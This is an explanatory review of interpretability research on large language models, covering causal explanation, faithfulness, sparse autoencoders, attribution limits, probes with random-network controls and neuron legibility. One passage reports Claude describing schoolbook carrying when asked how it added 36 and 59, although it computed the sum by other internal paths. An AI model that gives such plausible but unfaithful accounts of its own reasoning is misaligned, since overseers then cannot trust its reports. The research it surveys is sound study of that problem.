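# Interpretability of large general-purpose models through causal and human-like structure

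## What it means to explain a large model

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained model produces its outputs. The hardest models to explain are domain-general ones, which learn from broad data to do many kinds of task. Large language models such as Claude and GPT are the best-known examples. Most researchers try to explain a model after it has been trained. Others change the model itself so that it has to compute through things people can already follow, such as causal variables, named concepts or a small number of connections, or so that it learns in a more human-like way. Researchers still disagree about whether such structure makes a general model's actual reasoning easier to explain, and about how much it reduces the model's capability.

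### Why the weights are not an explanation

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. In a language model, the input layer receives fragments of text, a stack of hidden layers transforms them, and the output layer gives a probability for every fragment that could come next. Training adjusts the weights in a very large number of small steps, each in the direction that reduces the model's error. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) notes that engineers write the rules for training current systems, which have billions of weights, but not the behaviour that results.

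Anyone who has a trained network's weights can compute every activation on every input. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that this complete description falls short of understanding because it is not compact. The code that defines an image recogniser and its training fits in under 100 lines, and students learn it without much trouble, but nobody learns anything comparable from the millions of weights. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. No such short list of rules is known for playing Go well, and any short list leaves out a great deal that would improve play.

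Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of science. One could write out a language model as one enormous mathematical function, but the formula would not help anyone see why a particular question got a particular answer. They want an explanation to describe a mechanism, that is, the parts, what each part does, and how the parts interact to produce the behaviour.

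### Causal models, interventions and inductive bias

Understanding a mechanism means knowing what would happen if some part of it were different. A causal model represents that knowledge as a set of variables and rules for how some of them determine the others. For example, a model of a town might have three variables: whether it is raining, whether people have their umbrellas up, and whether the pavement is wet. Causes outside the model determine whether it rains. If it rains, umbrellas go up and the pavement gets wet. Someone who only watches the town will find that umbrellas and wet pavement always occur together, and can predict either from the other.

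An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the rules for the other variables unchanged. For example, handing out open umbrellas on a dry day does not make the pavement wet. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, use the philosopher James Woodward's general definition, in which X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable stays fixed.

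Suppose a learning algorithm is trained on a year of observations of the town to predict wet pavement. It can base its predictions on the rain or on the umbrellas, and both solutions fit the data equally well. Its inductive bias is whatever leads it to one such solution over another. The bias may come from the architecture, the training procedure or a deliberately added constraint. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which favours solutions that treat a cat in the corner like a cat in the middle.

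In this example, "causal model" can mean a model of the town or a model of the trained predictor's computation. If the predictor relies on umbrellas, a correct causal model of the predictor has an arrow from umbrellas to the answer, even though a correct model of the town has no such arrow. Explaining a network means giving a causal model of its computation, and that explanation can be right even where the network is wrong about the world.

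Researchers can change a network's internal activity and see how its output changes. In a test described in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The researchers found internal activity that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is better evidence that the model uses the information than merely finding Texas in its activations. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations, but a successful probe shows only that the information is there. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond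 doesn't use it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The same Anthropic work includes an example of a model giving a convincing but misleading explanation of how it reached an answer. Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found that it uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that computes the last digit exactly. When they asked how it had got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but had to find its own way of adding.

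In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model actually reached its output. They add that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. A system that highlighted random content words whenever the model was right and random punctuation whenever it was wrong would help users spot errors without showing them how the model works. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats usefulness as a third quality that must be measured separately.

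Jacovi and Goldberg consider perfect faithfulness an unrealistic goal because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They propose measuring faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or even for a given kind of input.

### Structure found afterwards and structure built in

Neurons in large language models seem rarely to represent just one thing. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated features of the input, which makes the network harder to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations. The network can tolerate the interference because most features are absent most of the time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. A network with two dimensions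 for five features stored only the two most important when all the features were common, but also stored others when they were rare. Researchers dispute how far this describes full-sized models, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure what would carry over.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) did for Claude 3 Sonnet. For an activation vector $h$, an encoder $f$ produces a list of feature strengths $z = f(h)$, most of them zero, a decoder rebuilds the vector as $b + Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary, and training minimises

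$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - b - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\right]$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second, with weight $\lambda$, penalises having many active features. Neither term measures what the original model does next with $h$. This is one reason Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) insist in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a feature can have a clear meaning, or be useful for steering a model, without being part of the mechanism the model uses.

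A sparse autoencoder is a typical source of post-hoc explanations, which researchers compute from a finished model that was not trained to provide them. With built-in interpretability, the explanatory structure is part of the architecture or the training and helps produce the output. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes distinguishing the two by whether the interpretable components lie on the path of computation that produces the output, so that changing them directly changes the result. Switching off a sparse autoencoder does not affect the model it describes. By contrast, the Backpack language model computes each prediction as a weighted sum of vectors that represent word senses, so it cannot make a prediction without them.

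Gao and colleagues sort the built-in designs for language models by five principles:

- Functional transparency uses only operations whose mathematical role is plain to see, for example a sum of separate curves, one for each input.
- Concept alignment ties internal variables to concepts that people have names for, usually by making the prediction pass through them.
- Representational decomposability keeps different factors in separate parts of the internal state, so that an editor can change one and leave the others alone.
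- Explicit modularization divides the model into modules and adds a router that picks which of them handle a given input.
- Latent sparsity induction keeps a standard architecture but trains it to use few connections or few active units, in the hope that small circuits for particular tasks will form.

According to the survey, each principle limits expressive power, requires extra supervision or makes training less stable. Researchers have tried most of the designs only at small or moderate scale.

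The path test is a good way to sort methods, but passing it doesn't show that a part is interpretable, since every neuron in an ordinary network is on the path too. A built-in design adds a label or a simple form for the parts, and the label can be wrong. Some models also let information bypass the interpretable parts through a side channel to protect performance. Gao and colleagues still count these models as built-in, but acknowledge that the side channel weakens the match between structure and explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example was attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh other words in the text when it processes a given word. Researchers treated attention weights as a ready-made explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

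### Three arguments about built-in structure

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin did much to make the case for building interpretability into models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that where a decision deeply affects someone's life, an explained black box is a poor substitute for a model people can read. If a second model explained the black box perfectly, it could replace the black box. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and nobody knows which ones. Even if the two models always agreed, the second could misrepresent how the first makes its predictions. For example, a black box might predict re-arrest from age and criminal history without using race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, an explanation model could reproduce those predictions with a rule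 about race.

Rudin also denied that readable models must be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score with more than 130 inputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the resulting policy that no black box should be used for such a decision unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model comes close in accuracy. The evidence is strong for the cases it covers, but Rudin makes the claim chiefly for structured data whose features already mean something, such as a count of prior arrests, and a page of text is not data of this kind.

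Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, approached structure through cognitive science. They distinguished recognising patterns from building models of the world, and took human thought to be mainly model building. They argued that machines that learn as people do should build causal models that support explanation and understanding, start from something like an infant's grasp of physics and of other minds, and reuse parts of old knowledge to learn new tasks quickly. For example, a child who watches an expert play an unfamiliar video game assumes that the character on the screen wants something, and uses this to work out which objects are good and which are bad. In this proposal, the machine explains the world. It is a further, reasonable hypothesis that people would find such a machine easier to understand, since they already think in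 terms of objects, goals and causes. But a network could learn an excellent causal model of the world and still store it in weights that nobody can follow.

The best-known reply to all such proposals is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019), who argued that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long ...". Looking back over 70 years of AI, he found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in their own knowledge of the problem, which helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computation, above all search and learning, then overtook these hand-built approaches.

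This history is hard to dispute, though Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, so some built-in structure did survive. His essay is only about performance. It gives a reason to expect that a model with human-friendly structure will fall behind an unconstrained one as computation grows. Sutton does not discuss whether the structured model would be easier to explain, or whether that might be worth the weaker performance.

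### Why generality makes it harder

For a narrow task, people can often write down the variables before they train anything. Rudin's rule list needed age, sex and prior offences. Nobody has a list that would cover everything people ask of a domain-general language model. The answer to the question about Dallas depends on a state, the sum of 36 and 59 depends on a last digit and a rough size, and a rhyming couplet depends on the word that will end the second line. Each prompt has its own short causal model, and the three models share no variables. Sutton would expect any attempt to write a complete list to go on for ever, because the contents of minds reflect an endlessly complex world.

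Lillicrap and Kording put the point in terms of compression. A system that does many things at a human level should be harder to compress than one that only plays Go or only labels pictures, because it has to do both. Much of what it has to learn also doesn't follow from any principle. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and they are red in a famous song. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object.

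This is a serious argument against a compact account of a whole general model. It is weaker against an explanation of one answer, because getting from Dallas to Austin does not use what the model has learned about balloons. Rudin notes that a logical model can be very large while its explanation of each prediction stays short. Lillicrap and Kording allow that strong modularity might make brains easier to understand than artificial networks. We might therefore be able to explain a general model one answer at a time, if it reaches each answer in a few steps and those steps correspond to something a person can name. Ordinary training does not require either condition. To impose them, a designer must either supply the variables in advance, for tasks nobody has listed, or find a way for the model to learn variables that people will recognise.

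## Why explanations produced after training can be wrong

Post-hoc methods produce results such as a score for each input word, a dictionary of features, or a small sub-network that reproduces some behaviour. The methods usually compute these results correctly, but errors arise when someone takes the results to show how the model reasons.

### Scores for the parts of an input

Input attribution starts from a model, one input and one output, such as the probability of a particular next word. It produces a score for each part of the input, which people read as a measure of how much the model relied on that part. Write $f(x)$ for the output and $x_j$ for part $j$ of the input. The gradient score is

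$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

which is the rate at which the output changes when $x_j$ changes by a tiny amount. A word cannot change by a tiny amount, so in a language model $x_j$ stands for one of the numbers that represent the word. The score is accurate, but few people want to know what would happen if "not" became very slightly less like "not".

Readers of an explanation usually want to know whether the answer would have been different without a particular word. A removal score measures this as $f(x) - f(x_{-j})$, where $x_{-j}$ is the input without part $j$. Deleting "film" from "the film was not good" leaves "the was not good". Other common methods replace the word with zeros or black out part of an image. The model may have seen nothing like these inputs in training, in which case its output partly reflects how it handles strange input. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026)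 avoid this problem in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* by training a model to fill in text where a special token hides some of the words. The model learns that this token means missing information, but most finished models have had no such training.

Many researchers prefer SHAP or Integrated Gradients, which compare the input with a baseline, for example a black image or a sample of the training data. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input. SHAP averages the effect of including a feature over many combinations of the other features. Both methods are complete, meaning that the scores $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the output on this input and the average output on the baseline $\mu$:

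$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

Both are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get on its own. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a method with both properties can do no better than guessing about how a model behaves near the input.

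A model with one input shows how this can happen. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, so that completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$. Now take three models:

$$f_A(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left|x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \qquad f_B(x) = \tfrac{3}{2} - \left|x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \qquad f_C(x) = 1$$

All three functions output 1 at both points, so they all score zero. But increasing the input slightly above 1 raises the output of $f_A$, lowers that of $f_B$, and leaves that of $f_C$ unchanged. The score can also change when the behaviour near the input does not. If we change $f_A$ only below ½, so that it outputs −4 at 0, its score rises from 0 to 5.

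The general theorem is about a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the input, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls. Specificity is the worst-case chance that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the worst-case chance that the user rejects it when the second is true. For every complete and linear method, and every rule for reading its scores,

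$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit. The theorem assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either of the two local behaviours with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but purely linear models do not. The proof covers continuous inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values. It does not directly cover inputs that only record whether a word is present.

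This is a worst-case result, so attributions might still be more reliable for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether a user could learn from attributions which way to move a feature to increase the output, and whether the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to chance. None of these networks was a language model. The errors matter in practice, since one study of clinical trials had concluded from scores near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on its measure of patients' survival.

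*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a related impossibility result for much simpler functions. When a function depends on even one group of correlated features, separate scores for each feature can fail to describe it, although scores for whole groups can succeed.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model, then running it many times to find out. If the model's output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in ten pixels of a watermark moves the output by more than 1%. The test raises no false alarms and catches over 90% of real cases. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could apply it to every word of a long document.

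### Probes and the dead salmon

A probe can find information that the network never uses. For example, a network can carry a property through all its layers simply because the property was in the input.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a control for such cases. Its title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance. In AI, the control equivalent to the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

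Researchers trained probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. In a third test, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The vectors that represent the words explained about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them, and about 38% after passing through random layers. The final layers of the trained model did better than the random layers, so training had added some information about location.

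Random layers still turn different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that one pattern goes with "wonderful" and another with "dreadful". Sentiment really is decodable from a random network, but the probe's success there gives no reason to think that BERT *learned* to represent sentiment.

The proposed test works for any method that gives a numerical score. Let $T$ be the score on the trained network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ the scores on $B$ randomised ones. Then

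$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised scores at least as high as } T}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 randomised networks scores as high as the trained one, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, randomise only some layers or use a partly trained network, depending on which rival explanation they want to rule out. Even after a good result, the property may be present in the activations without the model using it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to remove the property from the activations and see whether the output changes.

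### Sparse autoencoders under repetition

Researchers usually have a language model label each feature of a sparse autoencoder by reading the text that activates it. The labels alone do not establish that the model under study computes with these features. If it does, and the method finds them, repeating the method should find the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the autoencoders' starting weights. They matched the features in one autoencoder's dictionary to those in another's as closely as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. Only 30% of features were shared in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, and 42% in the much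 smaller Pythia-160M, with 32,000. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many unshared features had clear meanings. For example, one run found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest counterpart in another run responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's own units.

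The instability may matter less than these figures suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The average feature reappeared in about three quarters of the runs. The unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in each run. Each run seems to describe that region with a different set of directions, so the individual directions may not be part of the model's own structure.

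The number of features that recur across sparse autoencoder seeds depends heavily on the model. In a test on vision models, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) sampled 640 features in each of three settings. Of these, 50, 211 and 368 carried over to all four other seeds. On most of the autoencoders, the features that carried over accounted for more of the layer's activity than random sets of the same size.

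In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual quality scores could be used to detect a meaningless dictionary. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights, asked a language model to label the features, and tested whether the labels predicted which text would activate each feature. In many settings the scores were close to those for the trained models. The gap was wider for the smallest models and narrower for the larger ones, which had up to 6.9 billion parameters.

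In random networks, the autoencoder features mostly responded to one or a few particular words in every layer, while in trained networks they responded to a wider range of words in later layers. Heap and colleagues show that a high average score can come from simple patterns in the text, but they do not conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features to test whether autoencoders recovered the right ones. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four leading autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

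They then moved to real language models, where nobody knows the true features, and compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that kept some of their parts random or nearly random:

| Test | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activations from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
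| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, for example, the edit had to change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, while keeping French as its answer for which language people speak there.

The table makes the training look less effective than it was. The closest matches came mostly from a baseline whose feature directions started at random but could turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room to learn. When the directions were completely fixed, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing to around 0.6. The tests therefore detect some learning, but passing them does not prove that a dictionary contains the model's real features. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of these tests rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

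### Several explanations of one network

A circuit is a small part of a network that can produce a given behaviour on its own. Researchers look for one by removing components and checking that the rest still gives the same outputs, then try to work out what each remaining part does. They usually write as though there were one right answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively.

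One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits within it that each computed the function perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they listed every way of assigning logic gates such as AND and OR to its neurons that agreed with the activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 such assignments each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

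They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms that build exclusive-or out of simpler gates. They searched the network for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps, and tested each candidate with interchange interventions. An interchange intervention replaces part of the network's internal state on one input with its state on another, and the output should then change as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

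Adding neurons made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. Networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. This is slightly encouraging for general models, which must fit many tasks into the same weights. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can make such a count for a large language model, so the extent of the problem there is unknown.

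*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which an input $X$ is 0 or 1, two nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output is still correct if we delete only $A$ or only $B$, so $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and the two together all count as circuits. A preference for small circuits rules out the pair but leaves $A$ and $B$ tied, and because the network is symmetrical, no general preference can break the tie.

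An intervention can show that an explanation leaves out a pathway. If we set $X$ to 0 and force $A$ to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only $B$ predicts 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 instead refutes the explanation that mentions only $A$, so the correct explanation includes both. We knew where the two pathways were in this example, but in a large network, other components often take over when researchers disable one, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal these backups. Interchange interventions help, but if the rules for matching neurons to variables are flexible enough, even random networks can pass this test.

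Anyone who only wants to predict a model's outputs can use whichever circuit works, just as physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which posit different things but predict the same results. The choice of circuit matters when someone wants to change the model's behaviour. If the output in the small example is a dangerous behaviour, and an engineer who believes in the circuit with only $A$ disables $A$ to stop it, the behaviour will continue through $B$.

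The statistical remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to treat an explanation as an estimate. Researchers first state which questions $q$ the explanation should answer, which explanations $e$ they will consider, and how they will measure error $D$. The quality of an explanation is then its average error over the questions:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e)\right]$$

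If exactly one explanation has the lowest error, the task is identifiable. If several do, researchers should report all of them, for example by stating that either pathway is sufficient. This adds no new evidence, but it prevents a method from arbitrarily presenting one of them as the answer. Adding questions can shrink but never enlarge the set of explanations that answer every question perfectly.

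### Several models of one dataset

Two equally accurate models can also have contradictory explanations. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He pointed out that many regressions can fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different variables. For example, one model may predict wet pavement from rain and another from umbrellas, so faithful explanations of the two would contradict each other about what matters.

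In this case each explanation is right about its own model, but two equally accurate models can work in different ways. It would therefore be a mistake to treat either explanation as an explanation of the data, or to assume that it still holds after someone retrains the model from a new random start.

Rudin drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same effect. If a great many models fit the data about equally well, some are probably readable, and a suitable inductive bias could lead training to one of those. Her evidence again comes mainly from tabular data.

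### Whether a short explanation exists

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that there is a good explanation to find. They argue that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of weak interactions, so a mechanism simple enough for a person to understand would leave out most of what such a model does. They point to years of work on mechanistic interpretability with little practical result, and recommend studying patterns of activity spread across many neurons, much as meteorologists study pressure systems without tracking molecules.

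This extends Lillicrap and Kording's compression argument, and the limits of human attention support it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which people could mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. Even so, a single answer from a model may still have a short explanation. The comparison with weather is also imperfect, because researchers can record every activation in a network and intervene on any of them, whereas nobody can stop a storm, change one variable and run it again. A higher-level approach still faces the other problems in this section. For example, someone who finds a pattern of activity for honesty has to show that the model uses it and that a random network would not yield an equally good one.

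Hendrycks and Hiscott could be right about some behaviours and wrong about others. Researchers can use the error $L(e)$ to find out which. If even the best short explanation of a behaviour has a high error, no short explanation of it is good enough.

### Which limits researchers can remove

Some of these limits are specific to one method, and researchers can avoid them by using another. Running the model on nearby inputs shows which way its output moves, which SHAP scores may not show. An intervention can show that a model uses a property, which a probe cannot do.

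Much of the trouble with probes and sparse autoencoders comes from missing controls, which take fairly little compute to add. Several of the randomised comparisons need no retraining and take no more compute than a single run of the model. Retraining an autoencoder with new seeds takes more, but it shows which features depend on the random initialisation.

Several explanations may fit everything researchers have measured, and even the best short explanation may fit badly. These are limits in principle, so better statistics would reveal them but not remove them. To choose among explanations that fit equally well, researchers need new interventions or a reason to consider fewer candidates. Built-in structure could provide that reason, because a designer who makes a model compute through chosen variables has proposed an explanation before training starts. The trained model might still not use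 those variables, or might use them for something else, so the designer's explanation needs the same tests as any other.

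## How readable ordinary networks are without added structure

Nobody would need to build structure into a general model if ordinary training already gave it parts that people could read. Early attempts to read the individual neurons of language models went badly. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that year could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata recalls both results in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, but argues that neurons are readable after all. Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, an AI interpretability startup.

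### The neuron for cats and cars

Much of the early work used InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. One of its neurons responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to apparently unrelated things, and superposition became their leading explanation. If that explanation is right, many other combinations of things could have shared a neuron almost as well, so knowing which ones do is of little use. Researchers would then need a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool to separate them.

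Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article about the essay. He also rejects the circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, which first illustrated superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

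Without these examples, the case for superposition in real networks is weaker, though the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues still show that it can happen. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can have such neurons without superposition if its features are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores "cat" as (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). The first neuron responds equally to both, although the layer has a dimension for each and the two do not interfere.

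Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning branches into related meanings during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might take it for an arbitrary mixture. Such explanations are risky because almost any two things can be connected in enough steps, so the evidence is strongest where Cammarata followed neurons through training. He did this with the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained InceptionV1, and reports that they grew into neighbouring meanings.

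### Readable by accident

The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that the field had since adopted to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. If superposition were the explanation, neurons in the smaller networks would be expected to combine more unrelated things.

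Neurons in the last layer of an image classifier are relatively easy to interpret because they feed almost directly into output categories that already have names. Cammarata reports that the rest of the network is broadly legible too, but the figure of 99–100% is for the last layer. Older networks can be harder to interpret. For AlexNet, an early image network, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons gave a less complete and less understandable account than principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most.

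Cammarata presents the InceptionV1 result as good news about networks in general, but it is also evidence that architecture affects readability. Two networks of the same size, trained on the same data and differing only in architecture, varied greatly in how easily people could read them. So an inductive bias made one of them readable, even though nobody had chosen it for that purpose. A later change made for speed or accuracy could easily undo the benefit, and engineers who don't measure readability wouldn't notice.

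### What Goodfire measured in language models

Neurons in current language models have a slightly more complicated form than the simple units described earlier. Each one computes two weighted sums of its input $x$, passes one of them through a gate, and multiplies the results:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two sets of input weights. SiLU maps very negative numbers to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The activation $a$ can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs, or poles, can mean different things. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main role, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that the numbers depend on the threshold. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds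 weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and an auditor has to decide whether these count as one thing.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more exact tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This is an average over a large amount of text, much of it easy to predict, so some difficult answers could suffer more.

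They then traced, each time a neuron was strongly active, which earlier neurons had driven it and which later neurons used its output, and grouped occasions with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron, for example, was mainly about Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Grouping by connections improves on reading the texts that activate a neuron, because two texts that look unrelated may lead to the same computation. The study also includes baselines made from random directions, which help test whether a neuron is a better unit than an arbitrary mixture of neurons. Whether people can describe the neuron is a separate question.

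AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The study scored the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token. When these estimates replaced the real activations, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
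- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

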